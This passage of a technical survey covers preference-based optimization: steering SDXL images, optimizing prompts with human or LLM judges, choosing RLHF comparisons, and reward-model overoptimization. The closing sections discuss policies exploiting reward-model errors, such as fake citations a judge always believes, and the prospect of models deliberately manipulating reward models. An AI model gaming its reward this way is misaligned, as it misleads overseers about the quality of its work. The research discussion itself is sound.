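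SDXL is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps (50 in this case). At each step, a mechanism called self-attention relates every area of the picture to the others, using grids of features that affect layout, colour and texture. During the first 10 steps, MultiBO shifts, rotates and stretches these grids, then bends them around nine points. The remaining steps run as usual and turn the distorted features into a coherent picture.

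Shifting, rotating and stretching together take six numbers. Bending takes another 18 if each point can move both horizontally and vertically, so the search has about 24 parameters instead of 16,000. MultiBO applies the distortion to SDXL's middle attention layers, because distorting the early ones destroyed the resemblance to the original picture and distorting the last few changed almost nothing.

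In each round, the user sees four pictures and picks the closest to the one they want. The model generalizes the logistic link to four options:

P(user picks w) = exp(f(w)) / Σ exp(f(j))

The sum runs over all the pictures shown. If one picture has a utility of 1 and the other three have 0, the user picks that picture 48% of the time. One choice out of four carries up to two bits, twice as much as a duel. Fifty duels provide at most 50 bits, but by the earlier counting argument, 24 parameters with ten levels each need 80.

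The user can also pick several pictures, for example if each gets a different part of the scene right. MultiBO then makes the probability of each combination proportional to the exponential of its total utility. (The paper states that this reduces to the formula above when the user picks one picture, but that is true only if the user has to pick exactly one. With four equally good pictures, the first formula gives each a 25% chance, and the second gives each a 1 in 15 chance of being the only one picked.)

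To choose the next four pictures, MultiBO follows three steps:

1. Find the setting with the highest expected improvement.
2. Place four points between the current best setting and that one.
3. Shift each point at random, mainly in the directions in which the estimated utility changes fastest near the current best.

The result mixes small and large changes, and the software avoids calculating the joint expected improvement of four pictures, which would be slow.

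### How close the pictures came

The experiment used real target pictures because nobody can measure how close an image is to a picture in someone's head. A person started from a similar picture and steered towards the target for 50 rounds, with three runs per target. The table uses two automatic measures, CLIP for similarity in general content (higher is better) and LPIPS for visual difference (lower is better).

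| Search | Who or what chose | CLIP | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiBO, four pictures per round | Person | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| MultiBO, two pictures per round | Person | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| MultiBO on 100 directions in the original 16,000 | Person | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| MultiBO guided by CLIP | CLIP | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| MultiBO guided by LPIPS | LPIPS | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Direct guidance from the target | None | 0.98 | 0.20 |

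Showing four pictures per round worked much better than showing two, although users also saw twice as many pictures in total. Six were barely better than four, and ten were worse, which the paper attributes to users having too many options to choose reliably. Using a smaller search space also helped, since searching 100 directions in the original space gave poor results.

Oddly, people achieved a better LPIPS score than the search that used LPIPS to choose. The paper takes this as evidence that people notice things the automatic measures miss, but that doesn't explain why they scored better on one of those measures. People may have given more informative answers by picking several pictures at once, or the difference may partly be luck.

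Thirty volunteers who had not steered the searches then picked the two final pictures closest to each target. The paper does not report how many people did the steering. The closest picture scored 1, the second closest 2 and all others 3. MultiBO averaged 1.31, and the LPIPS-guided version came next at 2.36. Several of the other methods optimized general attractiveness and had no information about the target, so MultiBO's lead over them is weak evidence that it matches targets better. DEMON, which alters the noise during generation and can also use a person's choices, was a fairer comparison. It stopped improving after about 30 rounds and averaged 2.67.

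Some searches still failed to get close to the target in 50 rounds. One cause was that all four pictures sometimes looked equally good or bad, so the user's answers gave the model little to learn from. Another was that the search could only use distortions, so more answers won't help if no distortion can produce the desired change.

### Choosing a prompt by comparing responses

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well a language model does a task. Most automatic methods for improving prompts score each candidate on questions with known answers, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, ask the user to compare two responses instead. Their method, APOHF, works as follows:

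1. **Write the candidates.** The user supplies a few examples of the task or a first attempt at a prompt. A language model turns these into a large set of possible prompts.
2. **Turn them into numbers.** An existing language model gives each prompt an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Predict the utilities.** A small neural network h predicts each prompt's utility from its embedding. After every answer, the software retrains the network to match the user's choices under the logistic link.
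4. **Choose a pair.** The first prompt, x₁, has the highest predicted utility. The second has the highest upper confidence bound, here the predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty.
5. **Ask the user.** The language model responds to both prompts, and the user picks the better response.

At the end, APOHF recommends the prompt with the highest predicted utility among those it has tried.

The bonus in step 4 has to come from the network, because there is no GP to supply an uncertainty. For prompt x, it is

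ν × ‖∇h(x) − ∇h(x₁)‖

where ∇h(x) lists how much the prediction for x would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. If x and x₁ have similar lists, new data will move their predictions together, and a duel between them will teach the network little. The length ‖·‖ also discounts differences that earlier duels have already tested. The number ν sets how much the search explores. With a predicted utility of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.4, a prompt would therefore be chosen ahead of one with 0.8 and 0.1.

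The embeddings do much of what the kernel does in ordinary PBO. They let an answer about one prompt affect the predictions for others with similar meanings, and they come from a model already trained on a huge amount of text.

### A simulated user with weak preferences

Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 tasks in which the prompt has to convey a rule, such as how to transform a word. They simulated the comparisons instead of using human raters. Each prompt's utility was its accuracy on questions with known answers, and the software chose the preferred response at random, with probabilities given by the logistic formula. APOHF found better prompts than random search, a linear version of the model, and a Thompson sampling method that trains ten networks.

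The simulated user was very inconsistent. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so if the software didn't rescale it, the simulated user would prefer a prompt that was always right over one that was always wrong only 73% of the time. It would prefer a prompt with 90% accuracy over one with 80% just 52% of the time. Finding good prompts from such inconsistent answers is impressive. But the simulated user chose prompts by their accuracy over a whole set of questions, while a real user sees individual responses and may not know which one is correct.

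*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which provides regret bounds for related methods, also drew its comparisons from a formula. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did the same to study answers that arrive late or never. If only half the answers arrive in time, its method counts each win for the first prompt twice. Suppose users prefer the first prompt in 60 of 100 identical duels, but only 50 answers arrive, 30 of them for that prompt. Counting those 30 wins twice gives 60 out of 100, the correct rate.

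But ignoring the missing answers gives 30 out of 50, which is also 60%. So if delays are unrelated to the answers, as the paper assumes, the correction isn't needed to remove bias. The corrected method still had the lowest average regret over 29 prompt tasks with 500 candidates each. This may be because it counts a duel as a loss for the first prompt, the one it currently rates highest, until an answer arrives, which would lead it to try other prompts. If people take longer over difficult comparisons, neither approach fully removes the bias.

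### Language models as raters

A language model can make hundreds of comparisons without getting tired. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use one to choose between prompts. Their optimizer keeps a table of how often each prompt has beaten each of the others and repeats these steps:

1. Find the prompts that could plausibly beat the most rivals, given the uncertainty in the table. Use a random draw from the estimated win rates to pick one of them.
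2. Consider only the rivals that this prompt hasn't clearly beaten. Draw again, and pick the rival with the highest chance of winning.
3. Run both prompts on the same questions, and have the judge choose the better response to each.
4. From time to time, discard the weakest prompts and have a language model write variations on the strongest.

Unlike APOHF, the optimizer doesn't use similarities between prompts, so each duel provides direct evidence about only one pair. It makes up for this with many more comparisons, 750 in a standard search of 30 rounds with 25 comparisons each.

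Wu and colleagues tested the optimizer on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, with the model Llama 3.3 writing the prompts, answering the questions and judging the answers. If two answers differed, the judge chose the one it considered correct. If they agreed, the judge compared the reasoning. Among methods that don't use known answers, the optimizer had the highest accuracy on 13 tasks. On Web of Lies, which involves working out who is telling the truth, it reached 94%, compared with 86% for the next best method. Many of the other gains were small, and on two tasks the chosen prompts did worse than no special prompt.

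The judge's ability explains some of the failures. The table shows how often two judges picked the correct answer when the prompts led to different answers.

| Task | Llama 3.3 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying geometric shapes | 59% | 87% |
| Tracking seven objects as they swap places | 89% | 98% |
| Web of Lies | 85% | 99% |

On geometric shapes, the prompt that the Llama judge preferred was 60% accurate. Selecting from the same candidates by their accuracy on known answers gave 71%, so the optimizer had found a better prompt that the judge did not choose. In a separate test with 20 prompts, a perfect judge identified the best one by the fourth round, while Llama's top choice stayed around sixth to eighth place. Random errors should average out over many questions, so some of Llama's errors probably favoured the same prompts every time.

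Wu and colleagues also tested open-ended question answering, where Llama both guided the search and graded the final answers from 1 to 5. Because this could have inflated the results, they had four other models regrade the answers for one of the four tasks. The optimizer's prompts still beat a rival method's by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.18 under Llama's grading. Ten graduate students also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had graded differently, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer Llama had graded higher.

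Choosing the duels carefully made a modest difference. After 15 rounds, the prompts were 0.04 to 0.13 points better than with randomly chosen duels.

### One model as both writer and judge

*DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng et al., 2026) applies duels to the answers themselves. For each problem, a language model writes several solutions and compares them in pairs. A Bradley–Terry model estimates the utility of each solution, and Thompson sampling selects pairs of promising solutions for further duels. The language model receives a few of the best solutions with their estimated utilities and writes new ones, and the cycle repeats.

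The statistical model treats the utilities of different solutions as independent, so it can't predict how good an untried solution will be. Instead, the language model uses the earlier solutions and their scores to generate new ones intended to be better. PBO uses the kernel and the acquisition function for this purpose.

On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, the small model Gemma 3 4B started at 57% accuracy. It reached 90% after ten generations of 12 new solutions each, and eventually 94%. The strongest alternative was at least 20 percentage points behind. Using the same kind of duel to pick the best of many independent solutions did much worse, so most of the gain came from writing new solutions based on earlier ones.

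On 99 programming problems, the method scored 37.4% with a larger version of Gemma, over 12 points ahead of the other methods that repeatedly improve their solutions. This was a less pure test of the model's own judgment, because all of these methods also received results from a few public test cases. The search also took a lot of computation, generating up to 40 new programs in each of 200 generations, or up to 8,000 per problem.

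### Biases in the judge

The model judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Karlekar and colleagues discard the result if the two judgments differ. This removes a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for confident or familiar-sounding answers. They warn that their method will amplify such biases instead of correcting them.

A model might also overrate its own work compared with a person's, which would matter most on tasks where models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's collection of such tasks includes designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Checking which result is better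 is harder for work like this than for a multiple-choice question.

If a model favours its own work, the effect on a search would depend on where the candidates come from. Suppose a model overestimates everything it writes by 2 units of utility. In a duel between two of its own answers, the bias cancels out, so it wouldn't affect the searches by Wu and colleagues or by Karlekar and colleagues. But if the model compares its own answer with a human answer that is 1 unit better, it will rate its own 1 unit higher and choose it 73% of the time.

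A judge's bias towards a particular style is a problem even when one model writes all the candidates, because some answers will fit the style better than others. Each new generation builds on the winners, so the search can end up producing answers that match that style rather than correct ones. Comparing a sample of the judge's choices with human choices or known answers would help reveal this.

### Limits of searching through inputs

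These searches can select only behaviour the model can already produce, including behaviour it rarely shows unprompted. After seeing its earlier attempts, Gemma solved many problems it had first got wrong, without any change to its weights. But the search can't supply knowledge missing from both the model and its inputs, and it still failed on most of the programming problems with 8,000 attempts allowed for each. A good prompt makes unwanted behaviour less likely on the inputs where the prompt works, but it doesn't remove that behaviour from the model, and another input may bring it back. Removing it more generally would probably require changing the weights.

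A user who steers an image search can inspect the final picture before accepting it, but a prompt will go on to produce responses that the user hasn't seen and that may be worse. Karlekar and colleagues found that the best prompt from GEPA, a rival method that optimizes prompts using known answers, scored 67% on the mathematics problems used to select it but lower on new ones. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

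A prompt with no visible faults may still fail fairly often. If it gives a bad response to one request in 20, it has a 21% chance of producing 30 good responses in a row. That calculation assumes the 30 requests are a random sample of those the model will receive later. If a user tunes a prompt on simple questions about opening hours, the comparisons give no estimate of how often the prompt will fail on complaints or medical emergencies.

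## Selecting comparisons for a language model's reward model

Changing a language model's weights with RLHF takes far more answers than tuning its prompt. OpenAI's project to align GPT-3 used 40 labellers and over 100,000 labelled examples, as Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. A reward model can already predict many of the answers it receives, and it learns little from them. PBO avoids questions with predictable answers, so its approach might also reduce the number of labels RLHF needs.

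In a similar approach from 2017, researchers trained several reward models and asked people to judge the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that this made the results worse on some tasks. Their method, Bayesian RLHF, borrows more directly from PBO. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and the method picks two for the rater to compare.

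### Uncertainty in the last layer

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. The layers below turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called *features*. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so the reward is w·z, where w is the list of weights. Training finds the single best w but doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is.

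PBO applies the Laplace approximation to the utilities of settings, while Cercola and colleagues apply it to w. They train the reward model as usual, measure the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, and treat w as a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of curvatures. H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so it would have about 5 quadrillion entries for a whole network of 70 million parameters, but it has only about 262,000 for the 512 or so weights of the last layer. Using only these weights is called the *last-layer Laplace approximation*. Unlike a GP's matrix, H doesn't grow with the number of answers.

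With the logistic link, as *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out, the matrix is

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons so far, where d is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability of the answer. The number λ sets the strength of the prior, and I is the identity matrix. For a new pair with feature difference d, the standard deviation of the predicted reward gap is √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

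Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and raters have compared 40 pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. If every prediction was near 50%, each comparison adds about 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, which rises from 1 to about 11, while the second stays at 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in only the first feature then has an uncertainty of about 1/√11 ≈ 0.30. A pair that differs by 1 in only the second has an uncertainty of 1, so the model would learn more from a rater's answer about that pair.

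### Choosing a response and its rival

The first response is the one with the highest reward in a random draw from the posterior, as in dueling Thompson sampling. Each possible rival then gets two scores. S₁ is high if the rival looks strong, and S₂ is high if the model is uncertain about the probability that the first response beats it. The method rescales both scores to have the same mean and spread across the candidates, then combines them:

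J = α S₁ + (1 − α) S₂

Suppose one rival scores 1 for strength and −0.5 for uncertainty, and another scores −0.5 for strength and 1.5 for uncertainty. The more uncertain rival has the higher combined score at α = 0.5, by 0.50 to 0.25, but the stronger one does at α = 0.8, by 0.70 to −0.10.

### The Rosenbrock tests

Cercola and colleagues first compared Bayesian RLHF with a GP-based PBO method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose best point lies in a narrow, curved valley. Each search had up to ten hours. With two parameters, Bayesian RLHF's final error was 44% lower on average. With five, it reached PBO's final error 200 comparisons sooner. With ten, it completed all 4,000 comparisons, while PBO ran out of memory after 650. With 50, only Bayesian RLHF could run, and it was still improving when it reached the time limit.

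The baseline probably ran out of memory because of its code, not because of a limit of PBO. After 650 duels, a GP has at most 1,300 settings to model. Their covariance matrix takes up about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes. Menn and colleagues ran other PBO code on a 64-parameter test function and the 102-parameter walker. The baseline was also slow, completing only about 850 comparisons in ten hours with two parameters, so its higher error there may be partly due to having fewer answers.

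Both methods chose their own questions, so these tests compare a neural network with a GP and don't show whether choosing the questions helped. Another test, with two parameters, varied α over 38 runs. An even mix of strong and uncertain rivals needed the fewest comparisons, but the test didn't include random selection as a baseline.

### A test on a small language model

The language-model experiment did include random selection. The policy and the reward model both started from Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and the prompts came from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Another reward model, PairRM, provided the preferences instead of a human rater. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted the preferred response in new comparisons.

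| Selection | 1,400 comparisons, average of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (uncertain rivals) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (strong rivals) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version of the method beat random selection in both columns, which is encouraging, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Guessing would score 50%, and with 500 test comparisons, sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points. Random selection also did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so differences of a point or two between runs mean little. The largest gain, 8.6 points, is the difference between two single runs.

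It's also unclear whether the uncertainty estimate produced the gain. The best result came at α = 1, where uncertainty affects the random draw that picks the first response but gets no weight in choosing its rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploring matters less once the model has more data. Picking strong responses may also help by itself, and a version that picked them without the Laplace approximation would have tested this.

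The experiment did not use human raters or a large model. It also did not measure whether a policy trained on the better reward model gave better responses, and improving responses is the purpose of RLHF.

### Choosing the prompt as well

Mehta and colleagues let the algorithm choose the prompt too. They call the problem an *active contextual dueling bandit*: each duel takes place in a context, here a prompt, and the learner picks both the context and the options. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, works as follows:

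1. For every prompt and response, estimate the chance that the response beats a random one, with a lower and an upper bound.
2. For each prompt, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. Choose the prompt where these two are furthest apart.
3. Ask the rater to compare that prompt's response with the highest upper bound against a random response.
4. At the end, recommend for each prompt the response that had the highest lower bound at any point.

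Suppose one prompt has two responses with ranges of 60–70% and 40–90%. The highest upper bound is 90% and the highest lower bound is 60%, a difference of 30 points. Another prompt has responses with ranges of 75–80% and 10–50%, a difference of 5 points. The algorithm picks the first prompt because its difference is larger. The second prompt has a very uncertain response, but that response can't be the best one, so learning more about it wouldn't change which one is best.

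The guarantee covers the prompt on which the final policy does worst, so it is stricter than a guarantee on the average over prompts. With high probability, the loss on that prompt after T comparisons is at most proportional to Γ(T)/√T, where Γ(T) is an information term like the one in the PBO regret bounds. If the reward is linear in d features, the bound is proportional to d log T/√T, so halving it after a few thousand comparisons takes about six times as many in total. The proof assumes that the reward function and the win rates are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity.

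The language-model version keeps the selection rule but replaces the parts that the proof relies on. It uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one and treats the change in a response's log probability since the start of training as that response's reward. The software estimates uncertainty using *dropout*, which means it switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the predictions vary.

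Mehta and colleagues tested this version with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets:

- **Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data**, with responses written by machines.
- **Stanford Human Preferences**, with Reddit posts and comments.
- **Haikus**, with 28,000 requests for poems containing specific details.
- **Jeopardy!**, with 217,000 quiz questions, where a correct answer beats a blank and a blank beats a wrong answer.

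GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences and GPT-4o judged the results. Mehta and colleagues report gains of over 13% relative to the baselines with a limited number of labels. The advantage over random selection appeared mainly late in training, and they describe the results as somewhat noisy because they had the resources for only a few runs. On Jeopardy!, the active version more often left a question blank when its answer would have been wrong, but both versions rarely left questions blank.

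### A tenfold saving

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a far larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000.

The reward model has 100 extra output networks, or *heads*, on top of its shared lower layers. Each head starts from different random weights, so the heads disagree where data are scarce. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the software picks the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

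Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training, whereas the new one updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. A version that updated on the same schedule but picked pairs at random did much better than the standard method. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this figure comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

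### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on responses each model generated during training. Active selection chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO reward. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge.

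Random selection also did better than active selection on the largest model with all three GPT-5 judges. When the full GPT-5 was the judge, the model trained with random selection beat the starting model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for active selection. Active selection took 181 seconds per training cycle, and random selection took 9. Oh and colleagues think that a modern model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

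The one possible use they see for active selection is preventing training runs from collapsing. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points with random selection, depending on the judge, and hardly changed with active selection. But on general instructions, with one of the same judges, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Each combination had only three runs, so a single collapse can produce differences this large.

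Asghari and colleagues selected pairs by disagreement about the reward, while Oh and colleagues used the unpredictability of the responses and the size of the reward gap. Neither unpredictability nor the reward gap measures how much the model has left to learn about the rater.

*Information gain* measures how much a rater's answer is expected to reveal about the reward model's parameters. It is the uncertainty of the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. If every plausible reward model gives a 50% chance that the rater will prefer the first response, the information gain is zero, because the answer wouldn't help distinguish between the models. If half of them predict 95% and the other half 5%, the information gain is 0.71 bits. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a rule based only on the average would treat them the same.

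Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared selection rules on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons each and five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. Selecting by disagreement between models or by the unpredictability of the answer did worse than random selection with at least one.

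### Finding the best response and training a model

Even with a good uncertainty estimate, a selection method can choose the wrong comparisons if it was designed for a different goal. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models and tested several methods of choosing two responses to compare. A language model then scored the two responses. They used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each method's gain over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

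| Selection | DPO model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Thompson sampling, best response from each of two draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Thompson sampling, best from one draw and worst from another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

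Ordinary Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good responses but then paired them with each other, and a model learns little about what to imitate or avoid from a slight difference between two excellent responses. Such comparisons are useful in PBO, where the aim is to find the single best setting. But a language model has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones on prompts it hasn't seen, and it learns this better from pairs that clearly differ in quality.

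Selecting for large gaps saved many labels. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, both gap-based methods produced better DPO models than 60,000 random comparisons did. The method in the last row of the table did slightly better for DPO, and it needs no rater because it treats the larger model's response as always better. However, that method failed for the reward model. The gap-based methods did best there, but they needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset.

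These findings are hard to reconcile with two earlier findings. Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps but gained nothing, perhaps because both responses came from the same model and differed less in quality. Cercola and colleagues got their best result by comparing strong responses. Pythia-70M is so small that many of its responses are probably poor, so choosing stronger ones may just have removed the nonsense.

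The preferences in all these language-model experiments came from models, and there is less evidence from people. Gleave and Irving, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), tested active selection on human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement. On artificial data, their uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to the reward model's errors, which probably explains the failure. Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from a crowd of people, and none of their five methods predicted those labels well. They attribute this to differences between the people, since their method assumes a single set of preferences.

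### Errors beneath the last layer

The last-layer Laplace approximation assumes that the features are correct. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as one of the method's main limitations. The uncertainty of a reward gap is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50. If the lower layers give both answers almost the same features, d is close to zero, so the model predicts a tie with almost no uncertainty. A rule that selects uncertain pairs will then never show these answers to the rater.

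Adding more heads doesn't solve the problem, because any head gives identical scores to two responses with identical features. The uncertainty estimate from the 100 heads in the Google DeepMind study would also be zero for such a pair. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. In the Pythia experiment, training changed about 6 million parameters, but the uncertainty estimate covered only about 512 of them.

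The features can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this with a GP on top of a neural network, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. With an ordinary network, the model's predictions were certain even far from the training data, because the network gave distant points much the same features as points near the data. Constraining the network to keep different inputs apart made the uncertainty rise away from the data.

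*RewardUQ* compared four uncertainty methods on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. A last-layer Laplace method, simplified by leaving out the p(1 − p) weights, performed best in most settings. But it depended heavily on features from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With features from a general-purpose model, it did worse than methods that adjust the rest of the network. Starting from an existing reward model therefore makes sense when adapting it to a new subject, but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to build the first reward model.

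Zhou and Biyik instead estimate uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of all the network's parameters, including those in the lower layers. They find these directions from how the weights move during a short initial training run. Their method predicted preferences at least as well as the four alternatives, including the Laplace approximation, and ran about five times faster than training five separate models. The networks in the main tests had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

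A simpler precaution is to include some random pairs, which will occasionally contain two answers that differ only in the dose. If the lower layers are still training, the rater's choice can push the features of those answers apart, and the model can start to learn the difference.

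## Training a capable model against an imperfect judge

A reward model will score some answers incorrectly, however carefully researchers choose the comparisons. RLHF trains the policy to produce answers that score highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimizing the policy more strongly for high scores makes it produce more overrated answers.

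Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus an independent error, both standard normal. Quality and error each account for half of the variance in the scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. With 1,000 answers, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29, while a perfect judge would pick an answer with an average quality of 3.24.

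Searching harder still pays here, even though the score exaggerates the gain more and more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule for normal quality and error with mean zero:

expected quality = score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. A higher score therefore always means higher expected quality.

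That changes when very large errors are possible. For example, one answer in 1,000 might contain a trick that adds 20 to its score without improving its quality, such as a fake citation that the judge always believes.

| Answers to choose from | Quality of the winner, normal errors only | Quality of the winner, with the trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

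There is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 answers contains the trick. If one does, an answer with the trick wins however bad it is, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10.

The trick is a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², the largest of 1,000 errors is typically around 30 and the largest of a million is around 1,000, while the highest true quality rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. The winner is then almost always the answer with the largest error. Since the error is unrelated to quality, that answer is little better than one picked at random.

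PBO limits this damage in two ways. If its noise level is about right, the posterior mean already discounts a lucky result, much as the formula above halves the score. PBO also keeps having raters compare its current best setting with others. A second, independent judgment of the best of 1,000 answers would average 2.29 instead of 4.58, so an overrated setting soon starts losing duels. A frozen reward model, which developers stop updating before they train the policy, always gives the same answer the same score, so if it overrates an answer, the policy gets the undeserved reward every time it produces that answer.

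### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human rater with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Then they optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

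The experiments used two kinds of optimization. *Best-of-n* leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In both cases, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original policy. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as answers that the original policy would rarely have given become more common. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

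As optimization went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is *overoptimization*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Both depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.3, it peaks at d ≈ 10, and no gain is left at d ≈ 28.

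Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

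A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far but did not improve quality at a given distance.

Under the rule for normal errors, the gold score could never have fallen while the small model's score rose, so the fall must have had another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that adding length always improves an answer, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning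 formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality, and that correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem.

The gold model made the experiment affordable, but its labels were correct by definition, so the experiment couldn't include mistakes by human raters. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could.

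### Several judges instead of one

If some answers score highly by mistake, a natural precaution is to trust the score less where the reward model is unsure. A GP provides that uncertainty automatically. With neural networks, researchers usually train several reward models separately, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The five started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement between people, they flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional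 to the variance.

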